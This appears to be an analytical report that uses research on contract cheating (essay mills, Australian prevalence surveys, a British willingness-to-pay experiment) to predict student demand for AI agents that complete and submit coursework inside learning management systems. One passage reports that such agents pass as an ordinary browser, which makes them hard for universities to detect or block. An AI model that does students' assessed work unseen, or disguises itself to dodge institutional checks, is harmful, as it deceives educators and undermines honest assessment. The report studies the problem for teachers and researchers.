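# What contract cheating research predicts about demand for AI agents that do students' coursework

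## Contract cheating and software that does coursework

Contract cheating is the practice of handing in, for credit, work that a third party did without the university's permission. The third party may be an essay-writing company, a freelance programmer or a relative, and need not be paid. Researchers have studied the practice for twenty years, mostly by surveying students, posing as customers and testing whether markers notice. Since 2025 students have also been able to use coursework agents, which are AI programs that open a student's course site, do the tasks they find there and submit them. Much less is known about who uses these agents, so the older research on human ghostwriters is the nearest available guide. How well it applies depends on how similar using an agent is to getting a person to do the work.

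### Two definitions

The term "contract cheating" dates from a conference in Newcastle in June 2006, where Robert Clarke and Thomas Lancaster's *Eliminating the Successor to Plagiarism?* used it for work that students "have paid contractors to write for them". Software can detect ordinary plagiarism by finding the text that was copied, but an essay written to order has no original to find.

Clarke and Lancaster studied RentACoder, a website where customers posted programming jobs and freelancers bid for them. Most of the jobs were legitimate, but by checking the postings by hand, they identified 12.3% as students' assignments. They traced these to 236 customers, of whom only 8.1% had posted a single request. Over half had posted between two and seven, and the rest more, which led them to argue that the cheating was becoming habitual. The figures cover one site's customers and don't show how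 common the practice was among students. Frequent posters are probably also easier to recognise than people who post once, so the sample may lean towards regulars. Still, repeat buying is what one would expect if the first purchase is the hard part.

That first definition included payment, but later writers dropped this requirement. *A legal approach to tackling contract cheating?* (2017), by Michael Draper and Phil Newton of Swansea University, describes a relationship between three actors: a student, the student's university, and a third party who completes assessments for the student without permission. "Completes" here means contributing enough to leave reasonable doubt about whose work the assessment represents. This excludes a tutor who explains a method or a friend who corrects some commas, but includes a friend who writes the essay for free.

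The broader definition also fits software better, because there is plainly doubt about whose work an agent's essay is. The 2006 wording would miss a student who uses a free agent, since that student has paid no contractor. Draper and Newton had people and companies in mind as third parties, and whether a law written for them covers a program is a separate matter. Whether using an agent is misconduct also depends on whether the course permits it. At the University of Washington Bothell, an introductory AI course went from not mentioning AI tools in 2023 to requiring them in 2026, according to *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026). Help from a language model that is part of the coursework there may be misconduct in another course at the same university.

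### The trade in other people's work

The best-known sellers are essay mills, businesses that write assignments to order. In the 1970s, firms sold both ready-made and custom-written term papers on American campuses. Draper, Newton and a colleague reviewed the essay companies registered in the UK and found that all of them offered some form of guarantee that the work would be free of plagiarism. Customers could typically choose the grade, referencing style and delivery date, and sometimes ask for drafts. Such companies also write doctoral theses, and some services take exams for students.

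Medway and colleagues (2018) distinguish essay mills from what they call essay banks, where students choose from finished essays. Students also use file-sharing sites to get assignments and answers that other people have already written, often for the same course in an earlier year. This material is cheap to supply because nobody has to write anything new, but a copy may already be in the database that a university's plagiarism software searches.

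Students who use freelance sites such as RentACoder may still be dealing with a company. Clarke and Lancaster found signs that agencies selling assignments to students also worked on these sites as subcontractors, so a student might be two steps away from the person doing the work. In a later survey of the web, *The Phenomena of Contract Cheating*, Lancaster and Clarke (2007) sorted the sites they knew into auction sites, discussion forums, essay mills and feed aggregators, which collect postings from elsewhere. A student can also pay an individual directly, and QAA, the UK's quality agency for higher education, gives this as a reason not to draft a law around essay mills alone in *Essay Mills and the Case for Legislation*. Much of the help comes from friends, relatives and other students, who may do it for free.

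Some people will take a whole course for a student. The student gives them a username and password, and for the rest of the term they log in, post in the discussions, take the quizzes and write the papers. This service is less well known than the essay mill but more like a coursework agent, because the work is done inside the student's account and the student may never see it, whereas an essay mill sends back a file that the student has to open and upload.

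### What a coursework agent does

Most university courses now have a website where students read the material, take quizzes, join discussions and hand in work. The site runs on software called a learning management system, commonly Canvas, Blackboard, Brightspace or Moodle. A coursework agent uses the site through a web browser, much as a student would.

A student either gives the agent login details or lets it run in a browser where the student is already logged in, and types an instruction, which can be as loose as a request to finish everything due today. The software then works in a loop. It sends the current page to a language model as an image or text, the model returns an action, such as clicking a link or typing in a box, and the browser carries it out. The cycle repeats with the new page. This lets the agent find the list of assignments, open the reading, work through a quiz question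 by question and press the submit button. McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI*, a guidance page for its teachers, describes this process as needing no ongoing input from the user.

A student who uses a chatbot for coursework still has to open the assignment, paste the question into the chat, read or at least select the reply, and copy it into the course site. This takes little effort, but the student learns what the assignment was and has several chances to stop or change the answer. An agent takes over these steps too. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Anna Mills, who teaches academic reading and writing online, points out that students can then get their assignments done without ever finding out what they were. This report calls that full delegation, meaning that the student only gives access and, at most, approves the submission. Mills argues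 that making assignments more engaging, a popular remedy, cannot engage a student who never opens them.

Several educators have demonstrated agents doing coursework. In autumn 2025 Mills ran Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity, in a free Canvas account unconnected to any real class, and it immediately began completing quizzes. Some months earlier Tim Mousel, another educator, had posted a video of an agent completing a course in Canvas. In January 2026 both joined a panel at an institute of the American Association of Colleges and Universities, where the panellists showed agents taking quizzes, writing discussion posts and submitting essays. These demonstrations show that agents can do coursework, but not what mark the work would get from an instructor who knew the class, or how many students are using agents this way.

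In *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), California Virtual Campus collected reports from teachers in the state's community colleges that agents were completing quizzes, discussions and assignments in Canvas. It named Comet, ChatGPT's agent and Manus, and noted that such tools can pass for an ordinary browser such as Chrome because they send websites the same identifying text. Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) acknowledges that companies selling learning management systems cannot identify or block agents on their own. Mills found that a user had asked Instructure, the maker of Canvas, to block agents from logging in for students, and that the request was marked "Will not consider".

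These are general-purpose tools, but The Verge reported that in early October 2025 Perplexity ran a Facebook advertisement in which a "student" described peers using Comet's agent for their multiple-choice homework. Other sellers built products almost entirely for coursework, including Einstein and Silent Student, both from 2026.

### How much of a degree AI could do by late 2026

An agent that can submit coursework is of little use to students if the work is bad. In August 2026, a committee of students, faculty and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote that AI can give credible answers to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum", including essays, maths and science problems, proofs and programming assignments (Ad Hoc Committee on AI Use in Teaching, Learning, and Research Training, 2026).

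The judgement is based on five months of meetings, research and outreach across the campus, and "credible" is a lower standard than "excellent". But MIT's coursework is hard, and a student who wants to pass a required course at a less selective university needs much less than MIT-level proofs.

Individual teachers have come to the same view of their own courses. Christian Kästner teaches an upper-level course on building software around machine learning. In 2021 he tried the early language model GPT-3 on his reading quizzes, and its answers met his marking rubric without access to the assigned paper. He changed nothing at the time. In *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (Kästner, 2026), he reports that five years later agents could do every assignment in the course. The Bothell account makes a slightly weaker claim, that language models can complete most of the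 assignments in introductory AI. Both are computing courses, where one would expect AI to do well, so the MIT committee's claim about a whole curriculum carries more weight.

Agents still can't do some coursework. The MIT committee expected that learning goals built on labs, projects and performance might not need much adjustment, and it recommended oral exams, semester-long portfolios, and take-home work followed by a conversation in class. Kästner now tests understanding through exams, conversations with teaching assistants and a video demonstration. Most of these are secure assessments, in which staff can see who is doing the work. A semester portfolio or a recorded video is less secure because nobody watches the student make it.

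How much an agent can do for a student therefore depends on how the course is assessed. Mills notes that 57% of course offerings in California's community colleges were fully online in 2023, and that many of the students who take them have jobs or families that rule out regular trips to campus. The University of Georgia's *Assessment in Online Courses in the Age of AI Agents* (2026) puts the greatest risk in large required courses that students have little interest in. This is a sensible judgement by a teaching office, not a measurement.

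### What might change when the worker is software

Four things about coursework agents are worth predicting. Uptake is how many students use one, and for how much of their work. Price is what students are willing to pay and what sellers can charge. Detection is how accurately universities distinguish outsourced work from students' own, measured by the detection rate (the share of outsourced work that a university correctly identifies) and the false accusation rate (the share of students' own work that it wrongly identifies as outsourced). Deterrence is how far penalties, laws and course design keep students from outsourcing and sellers from serving them.

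Research on human ghostwriters can help predict demand for AI agents that do coursework, provided that its findings don't depend on the ghostwriter being human, though some probably do. A student who hires a writer pays for each piece, waits for it, can't be sure of its quality, and has to let a stranger know about the cheating. Software may remove one or more of these drawbacks.

A student who buys ten essays from an essay mill pays ten times and can reconsider each time. By Mills's account, in autumn 2025 Comet was free to students and ChatGPT's agent came with a subscription of $20 a month. Once a student has either, using it for another assignment costs little or nothing extra. Estimates of what students would pay for one essay may therefore understate how much work a subscriber would hand over, because a subscriber no longer has to decide whether to pay for each assignment.

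Commercial services deliver orders in under five days on average, and a quarter of them within 24 hours, according to Swansea University. That is too slow for a student with an essay due at midnight. MIT students told the committee that they were most tempted to hand their thinking to AI when they feared missing a deadline. The Verge found agents slow in its own tests compared with a person clicking through a quiz, but they are still faster than a five-day order. Software may therefore reach students who would never have planned far enough ahead to hire someone.

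The effect of quality on demand is harder to predict. Essay mill customers usually pay before seeing the work, without knowing whether the writer is competent, and the promised grades and guarantees on these sites look like attempts to ease that worry. A student using an agent can read a draft and ask for another at almost no cost. Students who delegate the whole task lose this advantage, because nobody checks the work before the marker does. Agents therefore reduce the risk of a bad essay mainly for students who still take some part in the work.

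A student who buys an essay can be exposed by the writer, and usually also by a company or a payment record. Draper and Newton point out that a single order can involve a company, a web host, advertisers and several bidding writers, each in a different country. A student who uses an agent has no writer to deal with, and so avoids the embarrassment of asking and most of the fear of blackmail. Some records remain, however. The University of Iowa warns its staff that a student who gives an agent a login also gives it access to grades, discussion posts and the class roster. Students may worry less about a company's server logs than about a person, or may not think about the logs at all.

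Each of the following cases tests at least one of these differences, starting with surveys on whether students had ever paid for an assignment.

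## How many students pay for assignments, from surveys in Australia

In the last three months of 2016, 14,086 students at eight Australian universities accepted an invitation to take an anonymous online survey about getting other people to do their work. The survey, reported in *Contract cheating* (Bretag, Harper and colleagues, 2018), covered seven behaviours, from trading notes to sending someone else to sit an exam. The behaviour closest to using an essay mill was obtaining a completed assignment to submit, which 2.2% said they had done.

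The survey's result has since become the standard figure for how many Australian students buy their work. *Academic integrity in Australian higher education* (Bretag, Curtis and colleagues, 2022), an infographic on the national regulator's website, gives 2% as the share who "buy". But the students who said yes could have got the assignment from anyone. Only 38 of the 286 who answered a follow-up question reported a payment, about 0.3% of everyone who answered the original question. Asked where the work came from, they ticked "student or former student" 174 times and "friend or family member" 148 times, against 30 for a professional service and 12 for a file-sharing site. Nearly a third of these students never handed the work in.

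All these figures are probably too low. Only 4.38% of students at the eight universities responded, and those with something to hide were probably less likely to take part. Some who did take part may also have lied. In the same survey, 27.2% said they had given a completed assignment to someone else, twelve times as many as admitted taking one. Some of this was probably harmless, since a student may lend an old essay as a model, and Bretag and colleagues didn't ask what happened to the assignments. But I doubt that harmless lending explains the whole difference.

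### Paying for honest answers

Guy Curtis, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, led a later study that addressed the problem of students lying in surveys. It covered 4,098 students at six universities and six independent colleges. Curtis (2021), in *1 in 10 university students getting away with online cheating*, points out that students may not trust a survey to be anonymous and gain nothing by being truthful. His team therefore donated money to a charity of each student's choice, and told half the students that the charity would get more if their answers were more truthful.

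The researchers had no way to check any single answer. Instead they used the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that the economist Drazen Prelec developed at MIT. Each student answers the question and also guesses what percentage of other students will give each answer. The method then scores each answer by comparing how common it was with how common students expected it to be:

score = log (actual share of students giving the answer ÷ average predicted share)

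The average here is a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n guesses. Suppose 6% of students say they have bought an assignment, and the average guess was 4%. "Yes" then scores ln(6/4), or about +0.41. "No" scores about −0.02, because 94% of students gave that answer, slightly fewer than the expected 96%. Students who answered "yes" therefore earn more for their charities.

This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own behaviour as a guide to other people's. A student who has bought an essay is likely to think that buying is more common than other students realise, and so should expect "yes" to turn up more often than students guess on average, and to score well. A student who has never bought one should expect the same of "no". In theory, telling the truth is then each student's best strategy as long as the others are telling the truth too.

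This scoring can penalise honest answers. If students thought cheating was more common and guessed 10% on average, the same 6% of confessions would score log(6/10), or about −0.51, and students who admitted buying work would reduce the donations to their charities. Few students are likely to have worked this out, even though the researchers gave them a link explaining it. Most were probably responding to the simpler message that honest answers meant a bigger donation. With the incentive, 2.46 times as many students admitted buying and submitting ghostwritten work.

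### From confessions to an estimate

Some buyers will keep quiet even with an incentive to be honest, so Curtis's team also asked students to estimate what proportion of other students cheated in this way, and what proportion of those cheats would admit it. According to Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’* (2021), the researchers combined both estimates with the admissions from the incentivised group.

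As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 students take the survey with the incentive and 30 of them (3%) admit to buying an assignment. On average, the students think that half of all buyers would admit it. If they are right, the true figure is 6%. They also guess that 12% of their fellow students buy assignments. The simple average of these three estimates is 7%. If the same 30 students had admitted to buying but the students had thought that only a quarter of buyers would admit it, the second estimate would be 12% and the average would be 9%.

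From its real data, the team estimated that 7.9% of students had bought and submitted an assignment, and that 11.4% had submitted work from file-sharing sites. Curtis calls these estimates conservative, but part of the gap between 2% and 7.9% comes from students' guesses about one another. If about 2% would have admitted buying without an incentive, multiplying by 2.46 gives roughly 5%, and the rest comes from the guesses. Students may know about cheating that their friends wouldn't admit in a survey, but they may also be repeating rumours.

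The two percentages can't be added, because some students will have done both. The incentive made little difference to how many admitted using file-sharing sites. Curtis told Times Higher Education that students seemed to find using these sites more acceptable than buying someone else's work, and that the gap between ordinary and incentivised answers tends to be bigger for worse behaviour. We would expect this pattern if the incentive were overcoming shame.

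More recent work gives reasons to doubt the truth serum. Neville and Williams (2025) tested it in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts from its plan, before any data are collected, and publishes whatever the results. The answers did not follow the pattern the method is supposed to produce, and this was the second registered report to challenge it. In a master's thesis, *A non-monetary truth-telling incentive*, Schneider (2017) compared the serum with an honour code among 736 students in Rotterdam. Both led more students to admit questionable behaviour than an ordinary survey did, with no significant difference between the two. The scoring may therefore matter less than a clear request to be honest.

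None of this makes 2% a better estimate than 7.9%. Students have an obvious reason to hide cheating and little reason to invent it, although some may have thought that a "truthful" answer meant a confession. It seems fair to estimate that 2% to 8% of Australian students have ever paid for an assignment, though the upper half of that range depends on how much one trusts the guesses.

### Higher figures from elsewhere

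Surveys from other countries vary far more. A review of 71 samples from 65 studies, going back to 1978, covered 54,514 students, of whom 1,919 (3.52%) had admitted to paying someone else to do their work. In the samples from 2014 onwards, the figure was 15.7%. The ten highest rates were all above 20%, and nine of them came from samples dated 2009 or later.

The samples are poor evidence for the apparent steep rise. Most of the larger studies took place in North America, while the more recent samples with high rates came from elsewhere, so part of the increase may reflect where the surveys were done. Self-reported cheating of other kinds also rose. About 70% of the samples consisted of whoever volunteered. The overall response rate, where it could be calculated, was 5.86%. In more than half of the samples, there was no sign that the researchers had promised students anonymity. Half of the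 samples had 365 students or fewer.

Most of these weaknesses would make the figures too low, since a student who has paid for an essay has good reason to ignore a survey about cheating. But that doesn't make the trend any more reliable. Eaton, Curtis and colleagues note in *Contract Cheating in Higher Education* that published estimates range from about 0.3% to 45%, partly because researchers define contract cheating differently. They accept that nobody knows the true share.

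The Australian evidence shows no similar rise. Curtis and Clare (2017), in *How Prevalent is Contract Cheating*, compared four Australian samples collected between 2004 and 2014 and found no clear trend in paying for essays. Western Sydney, one of the universities in that study, has continued to survey its students every five years. Curtis (2026), in *Does AI mean more uni students are plagiarising their work?*, reports that the share who had committed any form of plagiarism there fell from over 80% in 2004 to 57% in 2024. That total includes careless paraphrasing as well as ghostwriting, so it is weak evidence of how many students buy assignments.

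### Most buyers buy again

Repeat purchases matter at least as much to a seller as the number of buyers. Curtis and Clare combined their four Australian samples with one from Iran, for a total of 1,378 students. Each student read a short story about someone who pays for an essay and hands it in, then said how often they had done something similar. Forty-eight students (3.5%) reported doing so at least once, and 30 of them (62.5%) more than once.

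Only 48 students in the sample had bought assignments, and 26 of them came from the Iranian survey, whose 327 participants were all master's students of English. The Iranian rate was 7.9%, against 2.1% for the Australians, and it matches the estimate from Curtis's later study only by coincidence. The finding on repeat buying is more convincing because the two countries hardly differ, with 16 of the 26 Iranian buyers and 14 of the 22 Australian buyers having bought more than once. It also agrees with Clarke and Lancaster's count of postings on RentACoder, where few of the identified customers had asked for help only once.

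Curtis and Clare also offer evidence of repeat buying. In some earlier surveys, between 2% and 7% of students admitted buying work in the past year, which is close to the share who admit to it over their whole time at university. If each buyer bought only once in a three-year degree, the one-year figure should be about a third of the whole-degree figure. Repeat buying would explain why the two figures are so close, although the surveys also differed in wording and in the students they reached.

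In an interview with the Czech magazine Universitas, Guy Curtis suggests why students who buy assignments do it again. Those who get away with it learn that they can, and once they have persuaded themselves that it wasn't so bad, the excuse is easier to reuse.

Repeat buyers did not necessarily buy often, and a student who buys three essays during a degree still does most of the coursework. Nineteen of the 48 had bought two or three times, nine had bought four to seven times, and two had bought more often. Bretag and colleagues found a similar pattern among students who had obtained assignments from any source, paid or not. Of the 204 who said how often, 79.4% had done it once or twice and 2.9% ten times or more.

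### Which students buy

Language was the strongest demographic predictor of admitting to contract cheating in Curtis's study. Students whose first language was not English were three times as likely to admit to it as native speakers. Curtis attributes this to the strain of studying in a second language.

Bretag and colleagues found a slightly different pattern. Students who spoke another language at home made up 21.2% of their respondents but 40.2% of those who admitted to at least one of five kinds of cheating. After allowing for other factors, the researchers found that language was still strongly linked to getting help in exams, but not significantly linked to obtaining an assignment to submit. Most of those assignments came from friends and fellow students, so one possible explanation is that students working in a second language know fewer people who could write an essay for them, and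 are therefore more likely to pay. Neither survey tested this.

Dissatisfaction with teaching predicted obtaining assignments, as did being male and believing that there were many opportunities to cheat. Among students who admitted to cheating, 54.9% agreed that their teachers made sure they understood what assignments required, compared with 70.2% of the others. Those who admitted to cheating were also more likely to think there were lots of opportunities to cheat in their subjects (42.2%, compared with 28.5%). It isn't clear whether these views came before the cheating. As Bretag and colleagues acknowledge, students who want to cheat may notice opportunities that others overlook, and a student who has cheated may also find it comforting to blame the teaching.

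Curtis and Clare treat opportunity more literally, as the number of assignments a student has faced. In their Australian samples, first-year students made up 46.5% of respondents but 36.4% of buyers, while postgraduates made up 8.6% of respondents and 18.2% of buyers. This fits the idea that students are more tempted to buy as they face more assignments, but the comparison is based on eight first-year buyers and four postgraduate buyers.

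### What carries over to agents

If 2% to 8% of students pay for an assignment at some point, those students are the most likely early users of coursework agents, because they have already overcome whatever deters other students and could now get the same thing more cheaply. The number looking for help in any one term will be smaller, because the surveys count everyone who has ever bought an assignment.

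Copying from chatbots seems to have started in a similar way. In the 2024 round of the plagiarism survey, which added five other universities, 14% of students had used AI text without acknowledging it, but only 2% had done so without also plagiarising in other ways. That overlap of six in seven is more than chance would produce, even though over half of all students plagiarise in some way. Many more students use AI for coursework than misuse it. Stephenson and Armstrong's *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (2026) found that 94% of UK undergraduates used generative AI to support assessed work.

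Repeat use should carry over to AI agents too, because neither of Curtis's explanations for it depends on the worker being human. If anything, a flat subscription should increase it. But students who paid people mostly stopped at two or three assignments, and the surveys don't show whether they stopped because of money or conscience. If it was money, some of them may now hand over whole courses to agents.

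Students could already get work for little or no money, and their limited use of it is a reason for caution in predicting high demand for agents. More than a quarter of Bretag and colleagues' respondents had passed on a finished assignment, so free work was easy to find, yet very few students admitted submitting it. File-sharing sites are much cheaper than ghostwriters, but the estimated share of students using them was 11.4%, less than 1.5 times the 7.9% who bought custom work. Both sources are less convenient than an agent, however, because a friend has to agree to help and can get into trouble, and a shared file has to match the assignment.

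Online students made up 9.3% of respondents in the 2016 survey but only 4.3% of the cheating group, although the difference was not significant after the researchers allowed for other factors. Bretag and colleagues suggest that students who never come to campus lack the friends and classmates who supply most outsourced work. Students don't need such a network to use an AI agent, so this pattern looks the least likely to last.

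It is much harder to predict what students who have never paid for an assignment will do. They make up more than nine in ten students on every Australian estimate. Some would refuse to hand in another person's work at any price, while others may have found essay mills too expensive. These surveys don't separate the two groups, because the researchers asked what students had done when custom essays cost a significant amount. To find out how many would change their minds if essays were cheaper, researchers would need to ask about different prices.

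## What British students said they would pay for an essay

In 2008 and 2009, researchers offered 90 undergraduates at three British universities a series of imaginary essays at different prices. The essays were for a real assignment due a few weeks later, and half the students said they would buy at least one. The resulting paper, *Contract cheating & the market in essays* (Rigby, Burton and colleagues, 2015), estimates how much students would pay and how much the risk of being caught would deter them.

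The researchers used a choice experiment because they couldn't simply study sales. Nobody outside the trade knows how many essays students buy, and many advertised prices belong to sites that deliver poor work or nothing. A choice experiment is a survey in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in price and other features, and their choices show how much weight they give each feature. Researchers can use the weight on price to convert the other weights into money. This gives a person's willingness to pay, the highest price at which they would still buy.

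### Eight essays and eight gambles

At each university the researchers found a second- or third-year course with an essay that counted for much of the final mark. With the lecturer's permission, they invited the students to a session two or three weeks before the deadline. They explained the study and gave everyone the chance to leave, but nobody did.

Each student first predicted the grade they would get by writing the essay themselves. British universities award a first for marks of 70% and above, an upper second, or 2(i), for marks in the 60s, a lower second, or 2(ii), for the 50s, and a third for the 40s. Of the 90 students, 47 expected a 2(i) and none expected to fail.

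The students then made eight choices, each between three essays for sale and writing their own. The essays differed in grade, price (£25, £50, £75 or £100), chance of being caught (1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100) and penalty (a mark of zero for the course unit, or repeating the year). In one choice, the essays for sale were a 2(ii) for £50 with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a zero, a first for £75 with a 1 in 100 chance of a zero, and a 2(i) for £100 with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to repeat the year. The researchers chose the two detection rates as credible guesses because nobody knew the real one.

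Buying an essay is risky, so the researchers also measured students' attitudes to risk, this time with real money. Each student chose eight times between a safer and a riskier gamble. At two of the universities, the safer gamble paid either £4 or £3, and the riskier one either £8 or 20p. The chance of the higher prize was 10% in the first pair and rose by 10 percentage points each time. A student who cared only about average winnings would have switched to the riskier gamble at the fifth pair, but about half still chose the safer one there. At the end, a random number generator picked one pair, and each student received what their chosen gamble paid, plus £8 for attending.

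The researchers used these answers to give each student a risk score, τ. A score of zero means the student ignores risk and looks only at average winnings, and a negative score means the student would accept lower average winnings to avoid risk. The average score was about −0.25, so students tended to be somewhat cautious.

### Half never bought

Of the 90 students, 45 refused every essay. Of the other 45, seven bought an essay all eight times and ten bought only once. *Students as consumers*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the total as 177 purchases in 720 choices, so those seven students made nearly a third of the purchases. Just over half of the essays bought were firsts, and only ten were thirds.

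Of the 18 students whose first language was not English, 15 bought an essay at least once, compared with 30 of the 72 native speakers. Curtis found a similar pattern in Australia. But 18 students is a very small group, and they also expected lower grades than the native speakers did.

Half is far more than the 2% to 8% of Australian students who seem to have ever paid for an assignment. Some of the gap must exist because it is easier to say you would buy an essay than to commit the offence. The experiment also made buying more attractive than it really was, by offering a guaranteed grade for at most £100. *Students as consumers* put prices on the more reputable sites at about £101 for a 2(ii), £135 for a 2(i) and £270 for a first.

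### The willing and the reluctant

Rigby and colleagues expected students to be polarised about cheating, so they used a statistical model that assumes people fall into groups with different preferences. The version with two groups fitted the students' choices best. The paper calls them Class 1 ("reluctant" here) and Class 2 ("willing" here). The model estimates how likely each student is to belong to each group.

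Within a group, the value of an essay is a sum of three terms:

V = (b × price) + g + r

Here b is the weight on each pound of the price, g is the weight for the essay's grade, and r is the weight for the combination of risk and penalty. A student's own essay has no price and no risk, so its value is just g for the grade the student expects. The researchers estimated these weights, with a third-class essay counting as zero:

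| | Willing group | Reluctant group |
|---|---|---|
| Each £1 of price (b) | −0.014 | −0.029 |
| Grade of 2(ii) (g) | 0.999 | 0.737 |
| Grade of 2(i) (g) | 1.885 | 0.935 |
| First (g) | 2.609 | 3.088 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of a zero (r) | 1.284 | −3.314 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating the year (r) | 0.106 | −2.884 |
| 1 in 100 chance of a zero (r) | 0.399 | −3.628 |
| 1 in 100 chance of repeating the year (r) | −2.053 | −4.323 |

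The r weights reflect more than risk, because every essay for sale carried some chance of being caught. They also include everything else that comes with buying an essay, such as the time saved and the discomfort of cheating. This is why r can be positive for the willing group, who valued being spared the work more than they minded a small risk.

Willingness to pay is the price at which the bought essay and the student's own are worth the same:

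highest price = (g for own grade − g for bought grade − r) ÷ b

If the student expects the same grade that the bought essay would get, the two grades cancel out. A willing student facing a 1 in 1,000 chance of a zero would then pay −1.284 ÷ −0.014, or £92, to avoid writing the essay. If the student expects a third and the essay is a first, the amount is (0 − 2.609 − 1.284) ÷ −0.014, or £278. The published figure is £277 because the researchers took the median of 1,000 simulated values.

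The study's headline price of £277 applies to very few people. It is for students in the willing group who expected a third, under the mildest combination of risk and penalty, and only four of the 90 students expected a third. It is nearly three times the highest price in the experiment, and its 95% confidence interval runs from £184 to £613. In their online appendix, Rigby and colleagues give a value of £142 for a willing student who expected a 2(i) and could buy a first under the same conditions. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating the year, this falls to £60, the lowest value reliably above zero.

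By the same calculation, a reluctant student would have to receive about £114 to hand in a bought essay of the grade they expected anyway. Dan Rigby told Times Higher Education that buying an essay seemed "not a big ethical step" for students. That may be true of the willing group, but £114 suggests a fairly big step for the reluctant group, whether because of conscience or fear.

Two things predicted which group a student belonged to, language and attitude to risk. The model combines them in a score:

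s = −0.484 + (1.283 if English is an additional language) + (0.722 × τ)

The chance of being in the willing group is then e^s ÷ (e^s + e^−s), where e is about 2.718. For a native English speaker with a risk score of zero, this is 0.616 ÷ (0.616 + 1.623), or 28%. For a student with the same risk score who speaks English as an additional language, it is 83%.

### What happens as the price falls

The published weights can be used to estimate how many students would buy an essay at a given price. Rigby and colleagues did this for a first-class essay priced at £200. The calculation here is this report's own and uses lower prices, which matter more for coursework agents. It assumes a native English speaker with a risk score of zero who expects a 2(i), the most common prediction, and who can either buy a single first-class essay or write their own.

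Start with an essay at £100 and the laxest rules, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a zero. For the willing group:

- the bought essay is worth (−0.014 × 100) + 2.609 + 1.284 = 2.493
- the student's own essay is worth 1.885

The model turns these values into a chance of buying by raising e to the power of each, then dividing the bought essay's result by the sum of the results. Two options of equal value would each get 50%. Here e^2.493 is 12.10 and e^1.885 is 6.59, so the chance is 12.10 ÷ 18.69, or 65%.

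For the reluctant group, the bought essay is worth (−0.029 × 100) + 3.088 − 3.314 = −3.126, and the student's own is worth 0.935. The same step gives a chance of 1.7%. Since our student has a 28% chance of being willing and a 72% chance of being reluctant, the overall chance of buying is:

(0.275 × 0.647) + (0.725 × 0.017) = 0.19, or 19%

At £25, the chance of buying is 84% for the willing group, 13% for the reluctant group and 33% overall. At £5, it is 87%, 21% and 40%. Nobody in the experiment saw a £5 essay, so the £5 figures are based on the assumption that price has the same effect below £25. People sometimes respond differently to very low prices, and a £5 essay might have looked like a scam.

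Cutting the price from £100 to £5 therefore doubles the share of buyers, and about 70% of the increase comes from the reluctant group. Most willing students would already buy at £100, so a lower price adds few of them. If this is right, cheap software would mostly bring in students who would never have used an essay mill. However, this conclusion depends on the reluctant group's price weight, which the researchers had to estimate from students who rarely bought anything.

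Price also seems to explain only part of the refusal. In the model, 58% of students like this one would write their own essay even if they could get one free. At the £270 that reputable sites charged for a first, only 4% would buy. That price is also outside the range tested, and the estimate concerns one essay, whereas the Australian surveys covered a whole degree. Still, it shows that the trade can have few customers even when many students would buy at a lower price.

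### Risk and penalty against price

Under the harshest rules, a 1 in 100 chance of repeating the year, a £5 essay becomes much less attractive. For the willing group, its value is (−0.014 × 5) + 2.609 − 2.053 = 0.486, against 1.885 for their own work, and the chance of buying is 20%. The reluctant group's chance is 9%. Overall:

(0.275 × 0.198) + (0.725 × 0.090) = 0.12, or 12%

The same steps give the share of such students who would buy under each combination of price, risk and penalty:

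| Chance of being caught, and penalty | £100 | £25 | £5 | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, zero for the unit | 19% | 33% | 40% | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000, repeat the year | 12% | 31% | 40% | 43% |
| 1 in 100, zero for the unit | 13% | 26% | 32% | 34% |
| 1 in 100, repeat the year | 2% | 8% | 12% | 13% |

A free essay under the harshest rules would attract fewer students than a £100 essay under the laxest. For the willing group, moving from the laxest to the harshest rules reduces demand as much as adding £238 to the price. Essays in the experiment cost between £25 and £100, so no price difference the students saw could have made up for this.

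For a cheap essay with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught, the table shows at least as many buyers when the penalty is repeating the year as when it is a zero. This is because the reluctant group's weight for repeating the year is slightly less negative than its weight for a zero. The difference is almost certainly noise, since students are unlikely to prefer repeating a year and the standard errors on both weights are above 1. Small differences between the middle rows therefore mean little.

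Students in the willing group also didn't weigh the risk of being caught in proportion to its size. When the chance was 1 in 100, raising the penalty from a zero to a repeated year lowered what they would pay by £175. At 1 in 1,000, the same change lowered it by £84, when a proportional drop would have been about £18. The mere mention of repeating a year seems to have put students off, however unlikely it was.

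This is encouraging for universities, because both detection rates in the experiment were tiny, and even a 1% chance of being caught made a large difference when the penalty was severe. The experiment didn't measure how often markers and software catch outsourced work, though, and its students knew the odds because the researchers had told them. Real students have to guess, and those whose friends have all got away with it may guess that the chance is zero.

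The findings on risk should carry over to coursework agents better than those on price, because repeating a year is just as bad whether a person or an agent wrote the essay. An agent on a monthly subscription costs very little per assignment, which puts it near the right-hand side of the table, where the rules matter a great deal. The gap between the harshest and the laxest rules is 28 percentage points at £5, compared with 17 at £100. A university that can't detect agents, or does nothing when it detects them, gives up the one thing in the model that keeps demand for cheap essays low.

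The part of r that has nothing to do with being caught may not carry over to software. If the reluctant group's dislike of buying came from dealing with a human writer, it might be weaker for software. If it were half as strong, to pick a figure purely for illustration, the share of students buying a £5 essay under the laxest rules would rise from 40% to 67%, a bigger change than cutting the price from £100 to £5 produced. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the dislike was about the writer, because every essay in it came from a human writer.

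### Reasons for caution

The choices were hypothetical, so some students may not have taken them seriously. Others may have been afraid to admit that they would cheat, because academics from their own university ran the sessions. Rigby and colleagues tested for systematic misreporting and found no evidence of it, but they accept that they don't know the net effect of these two problems.

Ninety students is also a small sample for a model with this many weights. *Students as consumers* found that the 15 students from one of the three universities valued essays very differently from the rest. A first-class essay was worth £307 more than a third-class one without those students, and £247 more with them. The final model covers all 90 students and correctly predicts 83% of the choices. A model that always predicted "buy none" would be right about 75% of the time, because students chose to write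 their own essay three times in four.

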